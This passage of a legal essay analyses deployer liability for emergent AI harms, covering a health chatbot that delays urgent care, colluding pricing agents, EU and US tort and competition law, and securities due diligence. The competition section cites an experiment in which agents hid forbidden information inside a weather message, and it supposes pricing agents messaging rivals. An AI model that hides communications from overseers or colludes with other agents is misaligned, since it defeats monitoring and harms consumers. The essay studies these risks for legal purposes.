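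The Second Circuit's approach in *Novak* offers a narrow fix, because a failure to check can count as reckless where the firm had a duty to monitor. Suppose regulators required funds to simulate their agents with and without benchmark contracts and to review the trades every month. A fund that skipped the review could no longer defend itself by saying it had never thought to check. Extending recklessness to every firm that failed to look would be a mistake, because a finding of securities fraud can end a career, and a fund that tested its agent honestly and missed something hasn't defrauded anyone.

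## Negligence: what a deployer should have known

A deployer that tests its system badly, or never thinks to test it, can be liable in negligence even if it committed no fraud. A claimant has to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable firm would have done, and so caused a kind of harm that courts compensate.

Product liability cases are where judges have said the most about what a firm should have found out. Much of that law depends on what the firm could have foreseen, although lawyers call it strict.

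### Foreseeable risk in "strict" product liability

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) distinguishes three kinds of defect. A bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, and the seller is liable however careful its inspectors were. By contrast, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Nearly the same test applies to warnings. The official commentary excludes risks that nobody could have foreseen, but it treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Some states, including California, also let a jury find a design defective because the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which leaves less room to argue about what the maker could have known.

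Emergent effects fall almost entirely under the rules on design and warnings. Every user of the health chatbot gets the same system, so nobody gets a faulty copy. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that even egregious misbehaviour by a language model counts as a manufacturing defect. A patient would have to identify a better design, such as a chatbot that checks back with anyone who reports chest pain, or a warning that the company should have given. The company will answer that it could not have known about the effect.

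In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the leading asbestos case, the appeals court held insulation manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas for 33 years and developed asbestosis and then cancer. He sued the manufacturers but died before the trial. The court said they had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products, doing research in proportion to the danger. Doctors had been writing about asbestosis for decades, yet no manufacturer had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Borel.

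The health company would find it hard to meet this standard before launch, because a trial would need tens of thousands of users to be very likely to include even one person the chatbot harmed. A court probably wouldn't require such a trial for a product whose transcripts all look safe.

After launch, the company has 2 million users and the task is much easier. Suppose 4,000 of them describe symptoms that need urgent care, and a fifth of people with such symptoms put off care whatever they read. The chatbot's 100 extra delays then raise the share from 20% to 22.5%. If the company follows up those 4,000 users and 4,000 similar people who didn't use the chatbot, it has nearly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. People who consult a chatbot may already have been more reluctant to see a doctor, which would distort the comparison. The company could avoid this bias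 by showing a firmer message about urgent care to a randomly chosen half of its users, but each group would then be half as large, so it would need to wait longer for an answer.

So a claimant could plausibly argue that a reasonable company would have found the effect within a year or two of launch, but would have trouble arguing that it should have known on the first day. (How much such a test has to promise before it is worth its cost is a question for the comparison of standards later on.)

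### Warning people after the sale

A seller that learns of a danger after the sale may have to warn people who already have the product. Section 10 of the same Restatement imposes this duty if a reasonable seller would give the warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people at risk and reach them with a warning they can act on, and they must be unlikely to know about the risk already. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

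The drafters had physical goods in mind. A company that sold a lathe twenty years ago may not know who owns it now. In the commentary, the drafters therefore consider constant monitoring too great a burden for most products and expect the duty to arise mainly when someone brings new information to the seller. Prescription drugs and medical devices are the exception, because courts have long required their makers to keep testing and monitoring after sale.

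Much of the reason for that leniency doesn't apply to an online chatbot. The company has its users' accounts and conversation records, and can show them a warning the same day. It could still argue that one case in 20,000 users isn't a substantial risk. But the rate is one in 40 among the 4,000 users with urgent symptoms, so a court would have to choose which group to count. The smaller group seems right because the warning would be for them. Warning all 2 million users could itself do harm by sending healthy people to emergency departments.

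### Seller, modifier and business user

Only businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products have these duties, so it matters what a deployer does with the system it bought.

The health company comes closest to a seller. If it puts its own name on a chatbot that another firm built, the Restatement treats it much like the manufacturer. But it may not be selling a "product", because the Restatement's definition centres on tangible goods and excludes services. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If software is a service, the company still owes reasonable care.

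Many deployers also modify the general models they buy, by training them further on their own records, connecting them to their databases or writing instructions that make them more reassuring. Under the Restatement, the supplier of a sound component generally isn't liable for what another firm builds with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. A company that turns a general model into a health chatbot is therefore the maker of the finished product, and it can't rely on the developer's tests alone. The pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues support this, since changing an agent's memory and the form of its output was enough to change the prices it charged.

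The petrol retailers and the fund use their agents in-house rather than distributing them, so product liability doesn't cover them. Negligence does, at least in principle, just as a haulage firm can be negligent for failing to check the brakes on lorries it didn't build.

But negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Ramakrishnan explains that a firm generally has no duty to avoid causing "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without injury or damage. Judges fear that such a duty would expose firms to an unlimited number of claims. The motorists who overpaid for petrol and the traders on the other side of the fund's contracts lost only money. In most US courts, neither group could win a negligence case, even if a cheap test would have revealed the problem.

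Ramakrishnan would close part of this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Under his proposal, other firms in the supply chain might have a similar but narrower duty. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud. The victim had lost only money, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was a risk.

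Applied to deployers, the proposal would help the fund's victims, because the agent's trades would be market manipulation if a person made them on purpose, and the fund's own accounts give it notice of how the agent trades. It wouldn't help the motorists, because it borrows from the criminal law, and parallel pricing is lawful for human managers too.

### Foreseeable at what level?

When a claim falls within negligence law, the result can depend on how precisely the court describes the harm. The court can ask whether the defendant should have foreseen this event, this type of harm, or merely some harm.

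English judges have tried the broadest version. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dock workers let a plank fall into the hold of a ship carrying petrol. The plank struck a spark, which ignited the vapour and burned the ship. Nobody could have expected the spark, but anyone could see that a falling plank might damage something, and that was enough for liability. The Privy Council rejected this approach in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), after oil from a ship in Sydney harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's charterers weren't liable for the fire because, on the evidence at trial, they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water.

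That decision required a foreseeable type of harm, though not a foreseeable chain of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The workers had no reason to expect an explosion, but they should have expected that a child who played with the lamps might get burned, so the boy won.

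American courts often judge foreseeability at more than one level of generality in the same case. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man was injured when the blade of the trench-digging machine he was operating hit an underground electric cable. Florida's supreme court said that a company owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a general "zone of risk", and that the narrower question of whether the particular injury was foreseeable belongs to causation. OpenAI focuses on the narrower question in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. A claimant who relies on *McCain* will reply that a duty can exist even if nobody knew his plans.

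Suppose one of the health chatbot's hundred patients describes a pain like indigestion, reads a sensible answer and waits two days before learning that he has had a heart attack. If he must show that the company should have foreseen this event, he and every other patient will lose, because each conversation looked safe. If he only has to show that some harm was foreseeable, the test no longer rules out any cases, because any health service with 2 million users will harm somebody.

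Using the intermediate level settles less than it seems to, because someone still has to define the type of harm. The patient will call it delayed care after advice about symptoms, which anyone designing such a chatbot would list as a danger, while the company will call it delayed care after advice that contained no mistake, which sounds much stranger. *Hughes* favours the patient, because the Post Office wasn't excused when a familiar injury happened in an unusual way. The patient would still have to prove that the company did too little about the danger, and that the chatbot, rather than his own reluctance, caused the delay.

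### What the chatbot suits have decided

Court cases have resolved less than their publicity suggests. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the judge also refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, had agreed to settle the case along with four others. As a result, no higher court will review the ruling, and no jury will decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

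Google did not offer the chatbot itself. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the case, says the judge found it had sufficiently alleged that Google gave substantial help and actually knew of the dangers. A deployer's suppliers and partners may therefore face a question about what they actually knew, even when the deployer does not.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known of the California cases. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself argue that ChatGPT is a defective product under strict liability. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, they rely on the ordinary consumer's expectations of safety, so they may not have to prove everything that the Restatement's design test would require. They also claim negligence. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling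 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in October and expected them to join the group. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. They make a constructive-knowledge argument, that warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders should have made the company aware of the dangers.

Two other suits more closely resemble the health chatbot case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says that dangerous and inaccurate advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit over the death of a woman after the chatbot allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. The claimants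 in both suits can show a jury a bad answer, while the patient in the test case can show only a good answer and a statistic.

Whether a chatbot is a product may matter less than all this litigation implies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A jury can reach such a verdict without deciding whether a platform is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a California law that stops defendants in civil cases from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability, so they will probably concentrate on that.

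OpenAI and Character Technologies both built the systems they offer to the public. These suits are therefore of little help in judging a deployer that bought its model and tested it as well as an outsider could.

### Easier claims, or a shield for users

Ramakrishnan worries that even a patient with a strong case may be unable to prove carelessness. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and many of the independent experts who could testify used to work for them or depend on them for access. He proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury find negligence without further evidence about the developer's care. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

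Negligence law already allows something similar, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that don't normally happen unless someone was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a serious wrong if a person did it, whether it violates a clear expectation of safety, or whether it goes against what the developer intended. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself malfunctions by any of these definitions.

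The doctrine would help much less with emergent effects. Neither the health chatbot nor the pricing agents malfunction, so a claimant would have nothing to show a jury. Only the fund's agent might qualify, because its trades would look like a crime if a person had made them. But the people it harmed lost only money, so they would first need the wider duty of care to apply. When harm is visible only in aggregate data, a patient needs that data more than a favourable rule of evidence.

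In *Whodunit?*, Pearson (2026) proposes changing the law in the opposite direction. The end user of an AI system would be liable for what it does only if they were at least reckless, meaning that they realized such a wrong was possible and ignored that possibility. The developer would be liable instead, or the firm that brought the system to market if that was a different firm. One of his examples is an elderly blogger who publishes a scandalous falsehood that an AI program invented. Pearson thinks it's unfair to expect ordinary people to anticipate the failures of a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

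A user loses the shield if they have technical expertise in AI, if they knew or should have known that the same model had committed a similar wrong before, or if they deliberately chose a model that is obviously designed to be dangerous.

This is a sensible way to treat the blogger, but its effect on companies is less clear. Pearson would probably hold the health company liable rather than protect it, because the company takes a chatbot to market. The retailers and the fund look like end users, and a retailer that knows nothing about AI would keep the shield until it hired an engineer who did, which gives it a bad reason not to hire one. A firm can also test a model without understanding it. The researchers who ran two copies of a pricing agent against each other couldn't explain how the model worked internally, but they could see the prices it set. Limiting the shield to individuals who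 use AI for their own purposes would preserve most of the proposal's appeal.

### Foreseeability in European competition law

European courts have applied a similar standard to price-fixing. US law requires an agreement, but EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement, and a company can be responsible for one that someone else arranged on its behalf.

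In *VM Remonts* (2016), three companies had bid to supply food to schools and nurseries in the Latvian town of Jūrmala. An outside adviser helping with one company's bid used that company's prices to prepare the other two bids. The company said it had not known. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's conduct if it in fact directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the anti-competitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

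The last of these would suit an AI agent that can send messages. Suppose a retailer gives its pricing agent an email account, and the agent writes to a rival's agent about prices. The retailer didn't intend this and may not know about it. But *AI and collusion* (2026), a guide for businesses from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), already describes an experiment in which agents forbidden to share sensitive information directly learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. A retailer that knows this and still lets its agent write to anyone, with nobody reading the messages, could be said to have accepted the risk.

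However, foreseeability only makes the company responsible for someone else's part in a concerted practice. There must still be a concerted practice, and companies may adapt independently to prices they can see. The two petrol stations in the test case would probably escape liability in Europe too, at least under the rule on concerted practices.

In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system used by many Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a notice through the system's internal mailbox that it would cap online discounts at 3%. It then changed the software so that a bigger discount took extra steps. Some agencies said they had never read the notice. The Court of Justice held that sending it wasn't enough by itself to prove that the agencies knew about the cap. But together with other consistent evidence, it could justify presuming that they knew, as long as they could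 rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that they hadn't opened the message. An agency that knew about the cap could be presumed to have taken part in it unless it objected publicly, reported the cap to the authorities or regularly gave larger discounts.

The Intel employee who forgot his pension disclosures got the benefit of the doubt because the statute in his case required actual knowledge, whereas the travel agencies had to explain themselves. A deployer today might receive such a notice as a line in a vendor's release notes saying that the new version learns from all clients' prices. If the deployer's own AI agent processes its mail, the defence that nobody opened the message is harder to make, because the company set up the agent to open it.

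### Contractor or employee?

Under *VM Remonts*, foreseeability matters only for independent contractors. When an employee joins a cartel, EU law attributes the conduct to the employer whether or not the employer could have foreseen it. A deployer's knowledge could therefore be decisive or irrelevant, depending on whether its AI agent is more like a contractor or an employee.

The agent has a good deal in common with an employee. It works on the deployer's instructions, has no business of its own and bears no financial risk, and the deployer can restrict it or switch it off at any time. Under *VM Remonts*, even a nominally independent contractor counts as part of a company that actually directs its work. But a vendor often runs the agent on its own computers, updates it without asking the deployer and supplies the same system to competitors, and the deployer can't see how the agent reaches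 a price.

These opposing points apply more to the vendor than to the agent, though, so it seems better to treat the two separately. A vendor that serves several competitors is in much the same position as the adviser in Jūrmala, and a deployer should be liable for the vendor's misuse of data only if that misuse was foreseeable. An agent that carries out the company's own instructions is closer to an employee, and the company should be liable for the messages it sends. This can make a company liable for behaviour it couldn't predict, but employers have always run that risk with people, and a deployer can test a thousand copies of an agent before using it, which an employer can't do with a job applicant.

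The CMA's guide leaves the classification open, but its advice on shared software resembles the test for contractors. A business may be breaking the law if it can "reasonably expect" that a price recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. The guide advises businesses to understand the technology they rely on and, in some cases, to audit its data and methods. For language models, it suggests trying differently worded prompts and adding an explicit ban on collusion. Trying different prompts fits the evidence well, but the ban needs testing because experiments on such bans have produced conflicting results.

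The CMA may also be able to act when no company has done anything unlawful, because a market investigation allows it to remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached any understanding. The CMA could use that power in the case of the two petrol stations, but this wouldn't settle whether either company was at fault.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado tried to write a deployer's duty of care into statute with its 2024 AI Act, which required deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that had a risk-management programme, assessed its system's impact and met the Act's other requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. Firms could therefore know in advance what looking for a risk involved, which they rarely can under ordinary negligence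 law. But the duty covered only discrimination, so it wouldn't have helped the chatbot's patients unless the delays fell more heavily on a protected group.

The duty never took effect. Legislators postponed the Act to June 30, 2026, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on May 14. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting attention from the technology to the outcomes it produces. Until January 2027, a deployer in Colorado owes the care ordinary negligence law requires but has no duty under either AI law.

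The state published draft rules in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. The Chamber objects that this policy isn't binding and wants the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures rather than isolated errors. If the attorney general keeps to the policy, a deployer that merely failed to look for a problem is unlikely to face state enforcement in the law's first months.

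## Strict liability: paying for harm whatever was known

Under strict liability, a court doesn't ask what the deployer knew or should have found out. People harmed by an emergent effect who bring a product liability suit must still show that the product was defective, that the defect caused their loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. Other strict rules prohibit a particular effect, such as an artificial market price, and whoever enforces them must show that the system had that effect or was likely to.

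### One delay in nine

Almost every patient the health chatbot harmed could lose in court simply because they can't prove causation. Suppose again that 4,000 users describe symptoms that need urgent care, that 800 of them would put off seeing a doctor whatever they read, and that the chatbot causes another 100 to delay. The chatbot is then responsible for one in nine of the 900 delays, but nobody can tell which ones. A civil claimant normally has to show that the product more probably than not caused the harm, and each of the 900 can show a probability of only about 11%.

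US drug makers have won cases this way. When families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The chatbot raises the risk of delay by only an eighth.

A patient with evidence about his own case may have a stronger claim. If he typed that he was about to call an ambulance and then didn't, the chance that the product caused his injury is much higher than one in nine. A court could award everyone else among the 900 a ninth of their loss, which would make the company pay for roughly the harm it did. Few courts have been willing to do this without proof that the product injured the particular claimant.

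### Why higher prices don't count

Product liability law, like negligence law, generally doesn't compensate people who lost only money, such as the motorists who overpaid for petrol. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on four supertankers damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that buyers could protect themselves against such losses by contract.

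The motorists' claim is weaker still, since the petrol worked perfectly. The high price mainly moved money from them to the stations, whereas an injury leaves society worse off by the whole amount of the loss. Antitrust law deals with overcharges, and in the United States it triples the damages, but it requires an agreement. Without one, neither strict liability nor antitrust law covers the overcharge.

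European law draws the line in the same place. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable there for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. (JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses of its AI agent.)

### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. They can also claim wages lost because of these harms. The recitals, which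 explain the reasons for the rules, add that pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability.

The Directive settles a long argument by treating software as a product, whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, and its recitals explicitly include AI systems. But information is not a product, which could make it harder for the health chatbot's patients to claim compensation. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

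The health company will say that its chatbot, like a newspaper, supplies information. The patient can answer that the chatbot's software composes the advice, rather than carrying what a columnist wrote as a newspaper does, so the software itself causes the harm. The patient's argument seems stronger because legislators chose to include AI systems in the law, but the courts will have to decide.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can't cure a defect by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. To prove a defect, the patient has to do more than point to a better chatbot. He has to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect a health chatbot not to make one in 40 users with urgent symptoms wait.

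### Which deployers are manufacturers

Most of the liability falls on manufacturers, but many deployers count as manufacturers. A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts its own name on it. The health company is therefore liable for a chatbot it bought if it presents the chatbot as its own. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model was defective, and the patient can then claim the full amount from either firm. A contract between the two firms can't reduce what he receives.

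A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Turning a general model into a medical adviser could easily qualify. But if the developer authorised the change, it counts as within the developer's control.

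Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, concludes that a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT internally to draft letters to clients doesn't become a manufacturer by doing so. That looks right for software she bought, but the Directive also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, and it applies once they first use the product commercially. A clinic that builds its own triage program and uses it on patients could therefore be strictly liable, while a clinic that uses another firm's program under that firm's name usually wouldn't be.

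This is a strange result for a rule about emergent effects, because the second clinic chooses the patients, staff and surrounding procedures just as the first does, and may be the only firm able to see the effect.

### Systems that learn after sale

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after it released the product. That defence is now largely unavailable for software the manufacturer still controls, and it has control as long as it can supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers always has control.

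The European Parliament and Council of the European Union also addressed products that can keep learning after launch. A court assessing such a product's safety must consider the effect of that ability, and a recital states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour". This rules out the most obvious defence to a claim about an emergent effect, which is that the manufacturer didn't expect it. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one being assessed. The drafters had smart homes in mind, and the wording doesn't fit two rivals' pricing agents very well, since nobody uses them together.

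If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified version as reaching the market on the day of the change. A chatbot launched in 2025 would normally remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial change could bring it under the new ones. The ten-year period for bringing claims would also restart.

### Help with proof

Claimants will find it easier to get evidence. Once a patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from its existing records. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's bill expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents, while Finland's lets courts order only how existing evidence is presented.

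Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The official example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The health chatbot doesn't obviously malfunction, because its transcripts look fine.

The patient has a better chance under the rule for complex cases. If proving the defect would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect is likely, and he doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Once he establishes the defect, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect, as delayed care is for a chatbot that encourages delay.

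The company may rebut the presumption, and the one-in-nine figure would be its best evidence. To produce that figure, it has to compare its users' outcomes with those of similar people, which it may never have done. If it can't, it could have to pay for delays it didn't cause as well as those it did.

### The development-risk defence

Knowledge still matters under the development-risk defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or on having followed its industry's usual practice.

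The word "accessible" leaves some room for argument. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the old defence, an adviser to the Court of Justice contrasted research published in English by an American university with research that a scholar in Manchuria had published only in a local Chinese journal. A European manufacturer might be excused for missing the second. By that standard, a company would have no excuse for missing a pricing experiment posted online in English.

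Emergent effects raise the harder question of whether a defect is discoverable if a large enough study could have found it but nobody ran one. The defence's wording favours the patient, because it concerns what the state of knowledge allowed, not what a reasonable company would have spent. Researchers have long known how to compare two groups of patients. If courts read the defence this way, it would protect very few deployers whose AI has effects that show up in ordinary statistics.

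A company that knows how often its product harms people can't use the defence merely because it doesn't know whom the product will harm. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge heard claims from patients infected with hepatitis C by transfusions. Doctors knew some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period the claims covered, they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence didn't apply once the risk was known. The health company would be in the same position after measuring its harm rate of one in 20,000.

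For products the manufacturer still controls, the relevant knowledge keeps advancing after launch. The recitals refer to the whole period of control, so an online chatbot's maker probably can't rely on the state of scientific knowledge on launch day. The articles are less clear, because they mention both the launch and the period of control, joined by "or".

Countries may also do without the defence, by keeping existing exceptions to it or by adding new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Covington also lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the countries that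 keep it. So in most of these countries, strict liability cases over AI will still involve arguments about what someone could have discovered.

### An uneven start, and a directive that failed

Each country has to turn the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith found that by late summer Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, another twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on October 8, and Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it covers apps, cloud services and AI. Januschewsky found that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4.

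The delays matter because a directive binds governments and can't by itself impose duties on a private company. A patient in a country that is late in implementing the Directive would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. He might also have a claim against the state.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people with claims outside product liability. It kept fault as the standard but would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It left the types of compensable harm to national law, so it could have covered some financial losses. It would also have applied to deployers who weren't manufacturers.

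The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The official notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

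The argument continued in an October 2026 debate, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The charger comparison suits a malfunction better than an emergent effect. The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers and chatbots that injure people. The gaps left by the withdrawal mostly concern lost money and deployers that only use a product.

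### Beshada and its retreat

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. The companies replied that until the 1960s nobody could have known of the danger to people who worked with insulation. New Jersey's supreme court held that this was no defence even if true. A jury would judge the product using the knowledge available at trial, which is why lawyers call this hindsight liability.

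The court gave three main reasons. The manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries over everyone who bought the product. Liability would encourage safety research, since scientific knowledge at a given time depends partly on how much an industry has spent on research. And a trial about what experts could have discovered decades earlier would be long, expensive and confusing for a jury.

The second reason applies well to AI. The effects of the health chatbot show up in its users' outcomes, and the company has better access to those than any university. If the company can escape liability by proving that nobody knew of the risk, its own failure to look helps create that defence.

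But many lawyers thought it unfair to make a company pay for failing to warn of a danger that no amount of research would have revealed. Two years later, the court limited *Beshada* to its circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. It held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, but that the manufacturer must prove the information wasn't reasonably available. California accepted a similar defence in 1991 and Massachusetts in 1998, although Hawaii's supreme court had agreed with *Beshada* in 1987.

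*Feldman* gave New Jersey a defence similar to the European one, except that a manufacturer there could argue about what knowledge was reasonably available, while a European manufacturer has to answer for the most advanced accessible knowledge. In both places, the company that controlled the research bears the burden of proof.

### Section 11 and due diligence

US securities law has combined strict liability with a duty to investigate since 1933. Before a company sells new securities to the public, it normally files a registration statement about its business. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if that document misstates an important fact or leaves out one it should have included. The issuing company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. The Supreme Court has described its liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

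Directors and the banks that sell the securities, known as underwriters, have a due-diligence defence. They must prove they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the document. For the parts an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

The classic case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys and went bankrupt about 17 months after selling bonds with a misleading prospectus. Its underwriters had asked management sensible questions and believed the answers, but the judge ruled that they should have checked those answers against the company's records. One outside director had joined the board only a month before the sale and had relied on his colleagues' assurances. He was also liable, except for errors in the audited figures, which he was entitled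 to rely on.

Under this split, the company benefits from an investigation only if it prevents an error, while the underwriter benefits from having investigated properly even if the error remains. The underwriter can also refuse to sell the securities until it gets answers. An equivalent rule for AI could make the health company liable for harm without exception, while its directors or an outside tester could escape personal liability by showing that they had properly examined the users' outcomes.

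Such a law would probably share a weakness of the rule for certified parts. A director who has an expert's certificate has little reason to check the work behind it, so people would want a certificate from whichever tester asked the fewest questions. *BarChris* is a partial safeguard, since the court held the auditors to their own standard of investigation and found that they had not met it.

Section 11 liability is also easier to avoid than it looks, because it depends on how the company words its claims. If the health company states in its prospectus that the chatbot doesn't delay care, and it does, the company is liable to investors even if nobody had tested the claim. It has more protection if it states only that it *believes* the chatbot doesn't delay care. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns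 out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. What the company knew can therefore matter even under Section 11.

### Rules about effects in markets

Compensation law mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a strict rule for the petrol retailers or the fund has to prohibit something about the system or its effect on the market.

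Harrington's proposed ban would make it illegal to use a pricing algorithm with properties that support supracompetitive prices, whatever its owner intended. To identify those properties, he suggests training programs in simulated markets and comparing those that arrive at high prices with those that don't. Researchers would then forbid the suspicious properties in the simulation and check whether this lowers prices while preserving the programs' useful functions. Finally, investigators would test real programs for those properties.

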